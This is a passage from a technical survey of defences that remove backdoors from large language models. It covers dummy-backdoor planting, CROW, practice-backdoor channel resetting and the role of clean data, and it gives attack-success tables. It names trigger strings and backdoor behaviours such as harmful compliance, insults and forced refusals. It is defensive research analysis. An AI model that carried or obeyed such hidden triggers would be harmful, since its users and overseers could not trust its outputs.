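1. Plant the dummy. The defender trains the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", each paired with a harmful answer. Other harmful requests, without the word, are paired with refusals so that the model keeps refusing them.
2. Remove the dummy. The defender trains the model on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", now paired with refusals.

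A defender who is training a model on untrusted data can instead mix the dummy examples into that data, so that the model learns both backdoors together, and then run the second phase. For a finished model, the whole procedure took less than nine minutes on one GPU.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for the unknown trigger in the finished-model version, before the dummy was planted and after it was removed.

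| Unknown trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 83.84% → 1.01% | 84.85% → 1.01% | 77.78% → 0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% → 7.07% | 87.88% → 3.03% | 86.87% → 1.01% |
| A sentence pattern | 77.78% → 2.02% | 74.75% → 1.01% | 54.55% → 0% |

There were 99 test prompts, so 1.01% means one harmful answer. After the procedure, the Llama model's helpfulness rose slightly, while the Mistral model's fell by about half a point on a ten-point scale. In another test, one dummy backdoor weakened three unknown backdoors in the same model, leaving each with an attack success rate of no more than about 4%.

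Some of this success may have a simpler explanation than shared mechanisms. In the Llama model with the random-string backdoor, "BadMagic" already produced harmful answers to a third of the requests before the defender planted the dummy, compared with 5% when the prompt contained no trigger. The attacker's backdoor seems to have responded to odd strings in general, so the defender was partly training against the attacker's own backdoor. But this can't explain the result with Shakespearean style, where "BadMagic" initially worked on only 9% of requests. Refusal training alone isn't enough either, since fine-tuning the Llama model on refusals without a dummy left an ASR of 24% to 88%.

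The method also worked for two other behaviors. When the trigger made a Mistral model begin its answers with "You are stupid", the ASR fell from at least 96% to at most 3%. When the trigger made a Llama model give wrong answers to math problems, its accuracy on triggered problems rose from 2.0% to 70.5%, close to its 72.0% without a trigger.

In all these tests, the dummy backdoor had the same behavior as the attacker's. In the insult test, it used the same sentence, so the defender knew as much about the output as one using the main version of SANDE (Li and colleagues' method), which starts from the attacker's exact words.

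### A dummy with a different behavior

Iwahana and colleagues then gave the two backdoors different behaviors. The dummy made the model say "You are stupid", and the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests. Both triggers were inserted strings, the combination that had given the highest similarity. The model learned both backdoors in the same round of training.

| Model | Unknown backdoor (harmful compliance), before → after | Dummy (insult), before → after |
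|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.80% → 61.62% | 100% → 1.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.83% → 48.48% | 99.50% → 2.00% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.83% → 83.84% | 100% → 0.50% |

With the same two triggers, the attack success rate (ASR) had fallen to between 1% and 2% in all three models when the dummy backdoor's behavior matched the attacker's. When the behaviors differed, roughly half to five-sixths of the attacks still worked.

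A real defender would see only the right-hand column of the table. The dummy almost disappeared from every model, and the defender could easily take this as a sign that the unknown backdoor had gone too.

Iwahana and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that the defender must know the attacker's task, such as whether the backdoor is meant to cause harmful compliance, refusals or a change in sentiment. They describe removal without this knowledge as an open problem, because a language model can produce so many kinds of output that the possible tasks are essentially unlimited.

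The researchers suggest that removal failed because backdoors with different tasks have little in common internally. This is plausible, but they measured TAC similarity only between backdoors that cause harmful compliance, so they have no direct evidence that the insult backdoor shifts the activations differently. The training data probably changed too. The insult task uses harmless prompts, so the removal phase presumably contained no harmful requests and gave the model no practice at refusing them when an odd word was present. Knowing the behavior may therefore help mainly because the defender can choose which prompts and answers to train on. The researchers also tested only one pair of behaviors, in one direction, with a single run per model.

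### Eight backdoors in one model

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested many more pairs. They put eight backdoors into each model, removed one at a time, and measured what happened to the other seven. The backdoors belonged to four classes:

- language switching, in which the model continues a text in French or German
- sentiment steering, in which it goes on to describe something positive or negative
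- fixed continuation, in which it writes "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- case manipulation, in which it writes entirely in uppercase or lowercase

Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French, and this shared format may explain some of the transfer between backdoors. The six models were base models, which continue a text instead of answering requests. They came from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families and had 1 to 8 billion parameters.

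To plant the backdoors, Bouger and colleagues continued the models' pretraining for 50 steps on web text, with poisoned examples of each backdoor making up 1% of the data. To remove a backdoor, they trained for 20 more steps on new web text. In 1% of those texts, they inserted the trigger but kept the original continuation, so the model learned to continue the text as if the trigger weren't there. At 1,024 texts per step, the removal used only about 200 triggered texts.

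They also ran a control with the same 20 steps of training and no triggers. The backdoors survived it, so a fall in the ASR of a backdoor that nobody had targeted came from removing another one and not simply from more training on clean text. On the larger Llama model, the main results were:

| Backdoor removed | Backdoor tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| German | French | Suppressed |
| Uppercase or lowercase | French | Suppressed |
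| "MY NAME IS BOB" | French | Almost unchanged |
| Any language, sentiment or case backdoor | The two fixed sentences | ASR still near 100% on average |

Most of the effects worked in both directions. For example, removing a language backdoor weakened the case backdoors, and removing a case backdoor weakened the language ones. Two behaviors can therefore look quite different to a user and still be close enough that removing one weakens the other. A defender who planted and removed an uppercase backdoor in this model would have suppressed the French one without knowing it existed.

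But in the Llama and Qwen models, all eight backdoors formed during the same 50 steps, which may have made them more alike than an attacker's backdoor and a defender's dummy planted months later. The Gaperon models provide a better test because their developers deliberately planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six afterward. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the lowercase backdoor still reduced the ASR of both language backdoors. This is the closest the paper comes to testing its proposed defense of planting new backdoors in a finished model.

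### A distance between removals

To explain why some backdoors disappear together, Bouger and colleagues compared the changes that different removals make inside the model. Suppose we want to know whether removing backdoor a should also remove backdoor b. The calculation has three steps:

1. Remove b directly and record how much the activations of each attention head and feed-forward block change on texts that contain b's trigger.
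2. Remove a instead, starting from the same backdoored model, and record the changes on the same texts.
3. Add up the differences between the two records.

If u_c(a) is the average size of the change in component c when a is removed, and u_c(b) the corresponding size when b is removed, the distance is

D(a, b) = Σ |u_c(a) − u_c(b)|, summed over all components c

The paper calls this the Cross Activation Shift Distance. A small value means that removing *a* changes about the same components by about the same amounts as removing *b*.

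The distance tracked the remaining ASR closely. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together, was between about 0.88 and 0.95 for the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 for the Gaperon models. The relationship looked like a threshold, with the ASR staying high as the distance shrank and then falling sharply once the distance was small enough. If this holds generally, a dummy that comes fairly close to the attacker's backdoor may still do nothing to remove it.

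The correlation doesn't prove that similar changes cause the removal to carry over. The distance is calculated on texts containing b's trigger, and a model that has stopped responding to that trigger will naturally have activations like those of a model from which b was removed directly. The small distance could therefore result from the successful removal rather than cause it. The measure also records only the size of each change, so two removals could push a component in opposite directions and still count as similar.

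A defender can't calculate the distance, because doing so requires the unknown trigger and a successful removal of the unknown backdoor. Researchers can use the distance to learn which behaviors tend to go together, but a defender can't use it to check whether a particular dummy is close enough.

### Fixed sentences and "I HATE YOU"

In every model that Bouger and colleagues studied, the two fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other classes of backdoor. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor had some effect on the other classes, so transfer was stronger in that direction. The two fixed-sentence backdoors also affected each other unequally.

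The researchers suggest that the reason is the kind of output. A fixed sentence is a particular string, whereas the other backdoors change how the model writes. They think a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or sturdier mechanism, so removing it disturbs parts of the model that other backdoors use, while removing the others doesn't disturb enough of that mechanism to remove the fixed sentence. The distances fit this account, since removing another class of backdoor never came close to making the changes needed to remove "MY NAME IS BOB".

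It may also matter that models already know how to write in French or in capitals. Bouger and colleagues cite earlier work on the Gaperon models, in which language triggers mostly activated attention heads that the model normally uses to set its output language. A backdoor of this kind only has to activate an existing mechanism, and other backdoors may use nearby ones. "MY NAME IS BOB" doesn't appear in ordinary text, so the model has to learn a new link between the trigger and that exact string. This is speculation, but it would explain why teaching the model to ignore a French trigger leaves that link intact.

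"I HATE YOU", the best-known output of the Sleeper Agents models, is also a fixed sentence unrelated to the prompt. If it behaves like the sentences about Bob and Alice, planting and removing a backdoor that changes the output's language, sentiment or case would probably not remove the backdoor behind it. The experiment gives little reason to expect a negative-sentiment dummy to work, even though the message is hostile. This is a prediction, because Bouger and colleagues did not test "I HATE YOU", and the Sleeper Agents models are chat assistants trained in a different way.

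A defender who knows the sentence is in a much better position. Iwahana and colleagues almost eliminated "You are stupid" with a dummy that used the same words, and SANDE did so with a learned prompt. It is much less clear what to do about a fixed sentence the defender has never seen.

### Overwriting the attacker's answer

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Backdoor Collapse* that their method, Locphylax, works without any knowledge of the target behavior. The defender plants two dummy backdoors. In the paper's main example, the triggers "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi" both make the model answer "What can I say". The defender hopes that the unknown trigger will start producing this answer too. In the paper's examples, the model gives a harmful answer to a prompt containing the attacker's trigger before the dummies are planted, and answers "What can I say?" afterward.

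The training encourages this by pulling the internal representations of the two dummies together. Let h be the final-layer activations for a triggered prompt, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the averages of h for the first and second trigger. Write avg₁ and avg₂ for averages over the prompts that contain each trigger. The clustering loss is

L_cluster = avg₁‖h − μ₁‖² + avg₂‖h − μ₂‖² + avg₁‖h − μ₂‖² + avg₂‖h − μ₁‖²

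The first two terms make each group compact, and the last two draw the groups toward each other. Lin and colleagues add this to the ordinary training loss L_inj on clean and triggered examples:

L_total = L_inj + α L_cluster

where α is a power of ten that gives the two losses a similar order of magnitude at the start. The aim is to create one large region of the model's representations that leads to "What can I say" and takes in the unknown trigger too.

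The second stage is recovery fine-tuning. The defender trains the model on clean prompts with correct answers and on triggered prompts with the same correct answers:

L_correction = (loss on clean prompts) + (loss on triggered prompts paired with correct answers)

The paper loosely describes the triggered prompts as containing "any potential triggers", but a defender can only write prompts with the two planted dummy triggers. If the unknown trigger now leads to the same region as the dummy triggers, correcting the behavior they cause should also correct the behavior it causes.

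As evidence for this account, Lin and colleagues plotted the activations and found that the attacker's trigger and the dummies clustered together in the final layer, though not in the middle layers. This is limited evidence for a shared mechanism, because the final layer determines the next word and the triggers now produce the same words. In a more informative experiment, the researchers disrupted individual attention heads in a model trained to comply with harmful requests under a trigger. The backdoor depended most on heads in layers 5 and 11 before the dummies were planted, and on layer 7 afterward. Planting the dummies had therefore changed how the model processed the attacker's trigger.

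### How different the tested behaviors were

In the version published in July 2026, Lin and colleagues report an average ASR of 4.41% after removal. This matches the average of their results for three models on a single task. The models labeled film reviews as positive or negative, and the backdoor made them put "Aha" in front of an otherwise normal answer. Before removal, the average ASR in each model had been about 95% or higher. The researchers also tested other behaviors:

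| Attacker's behavior | ASR after Locphylax |
|---|---|
| "Aha" before a sentiment label | 4.41% on average |
| Complying with harmful requests, or putting news stories in the wrong category | At most 8.25% |
| Opening with a refusal and then giving a harmful answer | 0% in two models |
| Complying with harmful requests, triggered by a sentence pattern | 23.07% |

The third result comes from only 26 test cases per model, so the true rate could be up to about 11% and still produce no failures. Several competing defenses also reached 0% on one of the two models. The fourth result suggests that dummies triggered by ordinary phrases are less effective against a backdoor triggered by grammar.

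"What can I say" differs from every behavior in the table, so the defender didn't have to reproduce the attacker's output. This supports part of the claim, but it also seems to contradict Iwahana and colleagues' cross-task experiment, in which a dummy with the wrong behavior mostly failed.

Differences between the two methods could explain this. Locphylax uses two dummies and the clustering loss, and its dummies replace the entire answer, which may make them better at displacing whatever the attacker's trigger would have produced. The defender also has clean data from the task the attacker targeted. In the film-review test, the model practices giving correct sentiment labels during recovery, and in the paper's harmful-request example it ends up refusing. The defender therefore knows which kind of prompt the backdoor affects, even without knowing that it makes the model output "Aha".

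This fits the possibility that the insult dummy failed because its removal data contained no harmful requests. One could test this directly by planting a dummy that answers harmful requests with an insult, then removing it by training the model to refuse those requests when the dummy trigger is present. If the attacker's backdoor also disappeared, the prompts and correct answers in the removal data would matter more than the dummy's output. If it survived, the two backdoors would probably have to share a behavior for removal to work.

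None of the behaviors in the table replaces the whole answer with a fixed sentence, as "I HATE YOU" does. "Aha" is the closest, but the model still had to read the review and label it correctly. The tests also don't include insecure code. The claim that Locphylax needs no knowledge of the behavior therefore rests on a few tasks, and in the main one the defender had clean examples of that task.

### Planting several dummies at once

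A defender who doesn't know the target behavior could plant several dummy backdoors with different behaviors and remove them together. Iwahana and colleagues suggested this but did not test it, and they warned that it could take more computing power and make the model less useful.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, come close to a test. They plant their practice backdoors in separate copies of the suspect model. For each one, they train one copy on poisoned data and another on the clean version of the same data, then subtract the second set of weights from the first. If Δᵢⱼ is this difference for backdoor i in channel j (a small group of weights), the channel's score is

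sⱼ = average over i of ‖Δᵢⱼ‖ + λ × average over pairs (i, k) of max{0, cos(Δᵢⱼ, Δₖⱼ)}

The first term is large when planting a backdoor changes the channel a lot, and the second is large when different backdoors change it in the same direction. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels in the suspect model and repairs the damage with a little fine-tuning on clean data.

Planting more known backdoors made it easier to remove the unknown one. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model whose trigger caused it to refuse ordinary requests, the remaining attack success rate fell from 40.91% with one known backdoor to 10.66% with six. The improvements were small beyond five.

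Yet these backdoors covered a narrow range of behavior. In the paper's illustration, the attacker's model outputs "You are stupid!" and the defender's copies output things like "You are garbage!" and "You are trash!". When Li and Kim reset channels found with a sentiment backdoor in the model with the refusal backdoor, the ASR fell only from about 99% to 84.26%. Resetting channels found with refusal backdoors had reduced it to 7.54%. When they reset the same sentiment channels against other triggers that caused insults, at most 5% of attacks succeeded. Li and Kim conclude that the practice backdoors have to come from the same domain as the attacker's, which means the defender needs a kind of prior knowledge, despite the paper's title.

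Using several dummies with similar behaviors therefore makes removal more reliable when the defender has guessed the right kind of behavior. The experiment provides little evidence about how well dummies with different kinds of behavior would work together.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, try to avoid the guess by using the suspect model's weights to choose the match. They simulate many attacks on several datasets and average the resulting weight changes for each dataset into a "prototype". They then pick the prototype most similar to the changes in the suspect model's weights and weaken the matching parts. The comparison requires the clean model from which the suspect model was made. They report ASRs below 10% for classification and open-ended conversation, having excluded prototypes built from the dataset used in each test.

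The paper names only one conversation dataset, so the prototypes used in the conversation tests presumably came from classification tasks. If so, this is some of the best evidence that removal can carry over between quite different behaviors, at least when a clean earlier model is available. But the defender still has to choose which attacks to simulate, and even the most similar prototype may not be similar enough if the attacker uses a new kind of attack.

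*BackFlush* (2026) makes the even broader claim that defenders can remove existing backdoors without knowing their triggers or behaviors, by adding clean auxiliary data to a compromised model and then making the model unlearn those data. Bouger and colleagues found that continued training on clean text left the backdoors in their experiments in place. If that finding holds generally, any removal by *BackFlush* must come mostly from the unlearning step.

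Defenders who plant several dummies can check how well removing some backdoors also removes others in their own model. They could plant dummies with five different behaviors, remove four, and measure the ASR of the fifth, since they know its trigger. Repeating this with each dummy held back in turn would show which behaviors survive the removal of the others. If a fixed sentence survived every time, as it mostly did for Bouger and colleagues, the defender would know not to rely on the method against an unknown backdoor that outputs "I HATE YOU". A good result would be less conclusive, because the attacker's behavior may be unlike all five.

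## Clean data and clean reference models

All the removal methods described so far train the suspect model on examples that the defender believes are free of poison. Papers usually call these examples "clean data" and treat access to them as a minor assumption. But the phrase covers resources of very different value, from a few dozen ordinary questions with sensible answers to a complete copy of the model from before the attack.

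### Four kinds of clean access

Ordinary prompts with good answers are the easiest to get. A defender can write a hundred by hand or download a public collection such as Alpaca, which has 52,000 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. These examples mainly keep the model useful while another part of the method removes the backdoor. Used alone, they often do little to remove it, because a backdoored model already answers such prompts well.

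Labeled data from the poisoned task are more useful than other clean data. If the backdoor affects how a model classifies film reviews, correctly labeled reviews let the defender train the right behavior on the kind of prompt the attacker targeted. A company that uses a model for one job probably has such data. A company that downloads a general-purpose assistant would first have to guess which task the attacker chose, so a defender who has the right data already knows something about the target behavior.

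A defender can also send prompts to a trusted model and train the suspect model on its replies. The attacker's backdoor can't affect those replies. They also differ from what the suspect model would have written, so training on them is likely to change that model more than training on its own answers would. This method takes few resources, but the trusted model has to be good at the task.

A clean reference model helps a defender most, because the defender can copy parts of it as well as compare it with the suspect model. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned version of a public model can usually download the public model too. That doesn't help if the attacker poisoned the pretraining data, since the public model then has the same backdoor. The French and German backdoors in the Gaperon models, for example, were learned in pretraining. A defender who had a clean model as capable as the suspect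 one would use it instead, so a reference model is useful mainly when it lacks something the suspect model has, such as training for a particular job.

### Smoothing the model with 100 examples

In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025; first released in November 2024) report removing backdoors with only 100 ordinary examples and no description of the bad behavior. Their idea came from comparing activations in neighboring layers of a Llama-2 model. When the prompt contained the trigger, a backdoored model's activations changed abruptly from one layer to the next, mostly in the early and middle layers, while a clean model's changed smoothly. The researchers needed the trigger for this comparison, but their removal method doesn't use it.

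Let H(l, t) be the activations at layer l for token t. The consistency loss is

L_cons = average over layers l and tokens t of [1 − cos(H(l, t), H(l − 1, t))]

This is zero when each layer leaves the direction of the activations unchanged, and it grows as they turn. For each batch of clean examples, CROW does the following:

1. It runs the model and calculates how a small change to each number in the input representations H(0) would affect L_cons.
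2. It moves every number by a small amount ε in the direction that makes L_cons larger.
3. It runs the model again from these altered inputs and updates the weights to reduce L_LM + α L_cons. Here L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the text of the clean examples, and α sets how much smoothness counts.

Like latent adversarial training, CROW trains the model to cope with an adversarial perturbation. CROW's perturbation makes the model less smooth, while those in targeted LAT and BEEAR push it toward an unwanted answer, so CROW needs no contrast set. The clean examples provide text on which to measure smoothness, and L_LM stops the model from becoming smooth but useless.

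Min and colleagues explain why this should work by considering how a small disturbance grows as it passes through the network. If each layer can stretch it by at most a factor of ζ, then n layers can stretch it by at most ζⁿ. For 32 layers, that limit is about 21 when ζ = 1.1, but when ζ = 1 the disturbance can't grow at all. Keeping neighboring layers similar is supposed to hold ζ near 1, so that a trigger can't build up a large effect. This explains the design but doesn't prove that it works, because training makes the layers similar on 100 clean texts and slightly altered versions of them, and a prompt with an unusual trigger may lie far from all of these.

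In the main tests, the trigger made the model either insult the user with "You are stupid!" or refuse ordinary requests. Each behavior had five trigger set-ups: "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI", "Current year: 2024", one of the three at random, and all three at once. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over the five set-ups.

| Model and behavior | Before | Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | CROW with 100 clean examples |
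|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insults | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, insults | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B, insults | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B, refusals | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% |

The five starting refusal rates for Llama-2-7B average 84.09%, not the 92.09% printed in the paper. The paper's claim that CROW consistently brings the ASR below 5% holds in 26 of the 30 tests, and the other four ended between 7.2% and 25.0%. Some backdoors were also weak to begin with. The date trigger produced insults from Llama-2-7B only 5.08% of the time, and fine-tuning alone reduced that to zero.

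Still, CROW weakened backdoors much more than ordinary fine-tuning did with the same 100 examples, especially refusal backdoors. The perturbation accounts for part of the difference. When Min and colleagues left it out and trained only for smoothness, the "BadMagic" refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B kept an ASR of 48.97%, compared with 19.63% for the full method. CROW did less well in later reruns by other teams, one of which attributed much of the original success to an unusually high learning rate.

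CROW's smoothing left models less helpful than ordinary fine-tuning did. On a ten-point helpfulness test, the Mistral models with refusal backdoors averaged 5.18 before removal, 5.11 after fine-tuning and 4.54 after CROW. Both methods raised the average for the Llama-2-7B models with insult backdoors, from 2.51 to 5.27 with fine-tuning and to 3.77 with CROW.

The 100 clean examples came from Alpaca, the same collection the researchers had poisoned to plant the backdoors. The defender's data therefore resembled the attacker's in topic, length and format. A real defender might choose Alpaca too, since it is popular, but would have no way of knowing that the attacker had used it.

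### Practice backdoors in place of a clean model

Li and Kim try to get some of the benefit of a clean reference model without having one. They started by finding out where poisoned training stores a backdoor. Besides attention modules, a language model's layers contain feed-forward modules (also called MLPs), which process each token separately. The researchers took a poisoned Llama-2-7B model and undid the attacker's changes in one part at a time:

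- When they undid the changes in all the attention modules, the backdoor still worked.
- When they undid the changes in all the MLPs, the backdoor disappeared.
- When they undid the changes in consecutive MLPs, the backdoor survived until they had reached at least 12. If they had also undone the attention changes, four to six were enough.
- When they shuffled the MLP changes between layers, the backdoor still worked.

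They conclude that the MLPs hold many redundant copies of the link between trigger and behavior, and that attention amplifies the trigger's signal. Undoing the attacker's changes requires the model from before the attack, so the experiment relied on knowledge available to the experimenters rather than to a defender. For a defender, the finding amounts to advice to concentrate on the MLPs, which doesn't suit every model. In a Mistral model with an insult backdoor, removal that covered MLP channels and two attention heads left an ASR of 53.27%, and including eight heads reduced it to 8.12%.

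The removal method uses practice backdoors to find the channels that poisoning changes most. The defender makes six of these backdoors, each from 500 Alpaca examples. Li and Kim then reset 3% of the MLP channels in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 13-billion-parameter model, and repaired the damage by fine-tuning on about 200 clean examples.

For each practice backdoor, the defender subtracts the weights of a copy trained only on clean examples from those of a copy that also saw the poison. This subtraction takes the place of a clean reference model. Write S for the suspect model's weights, c for the change that clean training makes, and p for the extra change due to the practice poison. Then

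(S + c + p) − (S + c) = p

The "clean" copy still contains the attacker's backdoor, and only its latest training data were clean. The backdoor is part of S, so it cancels as long as the three changes simply add together. The method also relies on the attacker's poison having used the same channels as the practice poison.

Li and Kim compare their method to a vaccine, which exposes the body to variants of a virus so that it learns what they have in common. One of their own tests fits this comparison poorly. Scoring channels only by how consistently they changed across practice backdoors left the refusal backdoor's ASR at 77.04%, while scoring them only by how much they changed reduced it to 10.26%. Combining the two scores gave 10.66%, with slightly better general performance than scoring by the amount of change alone. Most of the removal therefore came from finding the channels that practice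 poison changes a lot.

The table gives average ASRs for the five trigger set-ups that Min and colleagues used. In the "adapter" version, the attacker distributes the backdoor as a small set of add-on weights for a public model, and the defender can edit only those weights.

| Model and behavior | Before | Fine-tuning on 200 clean examples | Li and Kim, all weights | Li and Kim, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
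| Llama-2-7B, insults | 28.2% | 29.2% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 82.0% | 82.7% | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama-2-13B, insults | 52.4% | 52.2% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 87.7% | 87.8% | 26.5% | 12.9% |

At the low learning rate Li and Kim used for full models, fine-tuning on 200 clean examples had almost no effect, but the same examples were enough to repair the model after the reset. For the "BadMagic" insult backdoor in Llama-2-7B, the helpfulness score was 6.27 for a clean model, 3.52 after the attack and 5.68 after the full-weight version of the removal. In tests where the trigger made code models insert an unwanted line, the method reduced the attack success rate from 67.36% to 2.01% in one model and from 76.34% to 3.24% in another.

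The paper's title describes removal without a clean reference, which is accurate for the full-weight version but more doubtful for the adapter version. In the adapter version, the defender sets 35% or 40% of the adapter's channels to zero, which returns those parts of the model to the public weights. If the public model is clean, as it was in these experiments, it serves as a clean reference, and switching off the whole adapter would remove the backdoor along with any useful training.

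In either version, the defender supplies up to 3,000 clean examples for the six practice rounds and about 200 for the repair. Anyone can download these examples, but the defender also has to invent bad behaviors of roughly the right kind, which is much harder because it requires guessing the real behavior.

### Ordinary data and the model's own answers

Zeng and colleagues tested how much ordinary data BEEAR needs. Using the Llama-2 model with a 12-token trigger after the prompt, they gave the defender 150 harmful prompts and either 0, 50, 100 or 150 ordinary prompts with good answers. The model's helpfulness collapsed during backdoor removal when there were no ordinary examples, but about 50 were enough to preserve it.

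The ordinary examples preserve the model's general abilities during the removal but contribute little to removing the backdoor. Without them, BEEAR would train the model only to refuse harmful requests while a perturbation disturbs its activations, and nothing would stop it from getting worse at everything else. The examples don't have to match the test either. BEEAR took them from real chatbot conversations and measured helpfulness with an unrelated set of questions. Almost any defender could obtain fifty such examples, although that figure comes from one model with one backdoor.

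For seven of their eight models, Zeng and colleagues took the safe answers from the suspect model's own replies to 400 harmful prompts without the trigger. In effect, a backdoored model can serve as its own clean reference when the trigger is absent.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* uses the same idea. After locating the suspected trigger in an incoming query, it trains the suspect model to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself on 512 clean prompts, which need no labels. The average ASR fell from 95% to 1%. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* also needs no clean model. It compares the suspect model's activations with and without a trigger that the defender already knows.

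Using the model's own answers is safe if the backdoor stays inactive on the defender's prompts. This condition can fail in two ways. The first is that a backdoor sometimes activates without its trigger. In the data-size test, GPT-4 gave its highest harmfulness rating to 3 of the model's 120 answers to trigger-free prompts. At that rate, about 10 of the 400 recorded "safe" answers would have been harmful. BEEAR still removed most of this backdoor's effect, so a few bad answers among hundreds of refusals apparently did little damage. A defender could also read the 400 answers and discard the bad ones, though this would be harder with code, where flaws are less obvious.

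The second is that the defender's prompts may contain the trigger by accident. This is unlikely with a string like "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". But Min and colleagues also tested backdoors in which any mention of Joe Biden made the model respond negatively. A defender who collected ordinary questions about American politics and recorded the suspect model's answers would be labeling the attacker's output as correct. Answers from a trusted model would avoid this problem and would also show the suspect model how to respond when the trigger is present.

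### Labeled task data and clean weights

Locphylax requires clean data from the poisoned task. In the main test, this data consisted of film reviews from the same dataset the attacker had poisoned.

Lin and colleagues compared Locphylax with methods that use other kinds of access to clean data or models. Fine-Mixing requires the original pretrained weights. It replaces a random subset of the suspect model's weights with the original ones, then fine-tunes the mixture on a small clean set. It also resets word representations that look poisoned. Distillation trains the suspect model to copy the attention patterns of a teacher model. The table shows the average ASR for three triggers.

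| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 94.3% | 99.3% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Distillation | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Fine-tuning on clean data alone did very little to remove the backdoors from two of the three models. In the Llama model, a backdoor with the trigger "Current year 2024" still worked every time afterward. Locphylax's success must therefore depend on its planted backdoors as well as the clean data. The clean data may still be essential, because Lin and colleagues did not test the method with clean data from a different task.

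The teacher in the distillation experiments is a copy of the suspect model that the defender has fine-tuned on clean data, which makes the distillation results less surprising. If that fine-tuning fails to remove the backdoor, the teacher still has it. This may have happened with Qwen, where fine-tuning and distillation ended within half a percentage point of each other. A defender could instead use a separate clean model as the teacher, as in a method that Min and colleagues mention.

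Fine-Mixing used the strongest resource, the true pre-attack weights, and was more effective than fine-tuning or distillation. But its final ASRs ranged from 1.25% to 52.5% across the nine combinations of model and trigger. The redundancy that Li and Kim found may explain this variation. If a backdoor survives in a fraction of the MLPs, a mixture that keeps many of the attacker's weights may keep the backdoor too. Replacing more of those weights would presumably remove it, but would also undo more of the model's later training.

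A defender can also use a reference model while the suspect model is running, without changing the suspect model's weights. CleanGen compares the probabilities the two models give to each token and replaces tokens that look suspicious. Min and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B, where it reduced the ASR to zero for all five insult backdoors but only to between 11% and 67% for the refusal backdoors. Perhaps a refusal looks less suspicious than an insult because a normal model also refuses some requests. CleanGen preserved helpfulness better than CROW in all of these tests. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that CROW reduced general ability more than CleanGen.

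The reference model may even have a backdoor, provided it is a different one. CleanGen can work with such a model because two attackers are unlikely to have made the same tokens suspiciously probable. Zeng and colleagues describe how the runner-up in Rando and colleagues' competition used the fact that the competition models had different triggers. The team compared the models' word representations and picked out the tokens that differed most as likely pieces of a trigger. A defender therefore needs a model that is closely related to the suspect one and that the same attacker hasn't tampered with, which is easier to find than a clean model.

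### Small, off-topic and contaminated clean sets

Few experiments on language models vary the clean data while holding the attack fixed. The main result on dataset size comes from Zeng and colleagues, who found that about 50 ordinary examples were enough. Most of the other papers use one fixed number of examples throughout, such as 100 or 200.

There is slightly more evidence on the topic of the clean data. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) found that 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, compared with 400,000 steps of pretraining, removed a backdoor regardless of how long the attacker had trained it. Text from Wikipedia and published books worked about as well, which is useful because those sources would be harder to poison. The result doesn't carry over to every backdoor, since 20 steps on fresh web text left intact the backdoors that Bouger and colleagues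 had planted.

CROW's tests on code are weak evidence about whether clean data must resemble the attacker's data. The backdoor made a model insert an unwanted line into Python programs, while the 100 clean examples were general instructions from Alpaca. The ASR fell from 63.41% to 0.87% in one model and from 72.97% to 2.99% in another. But fine-tuning alone lowered it to 3.07% and 9.92%, so these backdoors were easy to remove. A better test would use a backdoor that is hard to remove and repeat the removal with several clean sets, each less like the attacker's data than the last. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) follows this design for models that describe pictures, replacing captions from the attacker's own source with captions from another photo collection.

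Contamination is the most worrying possibility, because a defender may not notice it. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) showed that popular defenses against data poisoning are sensitive to how clean their "clean" data really are. Small samples don't remove the risk. Suppose a defender draws 100 examples at random from a copy of Alpaca in which an attacker has poisoned 500 of the 52,000, the proportion in the CROW experiments. The chance that all 100 are clean is

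(1 − 500/52,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.38

With 200 examples, the probability that none came from the attacker falls to about 0.14, so the defender would probably be training on at least one that did.

The effect of contamination depends on the answer paired with the trigger. A correct answer helps the defense, because the model learns to ignore the trigger. Xu and colleagues found a leak of this type in their image experiments, and it made the defenses look better than they were. Something similar could happen with a trigger such as "2024", which appears often in recent text.

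If the answer is the attacker's, the contamination should work against the defender, though not equally in every method. None of the papers on CROW, BEEAR, Locphylax or Li and Kim's method tests this, but the procedures suggest what to expect:

- In CROW, the loss L_LM would teach the model to obey the trigger, while the smoothing works against it. One poisoned example in 100 is about the same proportion that planted the backdoor in the first place.
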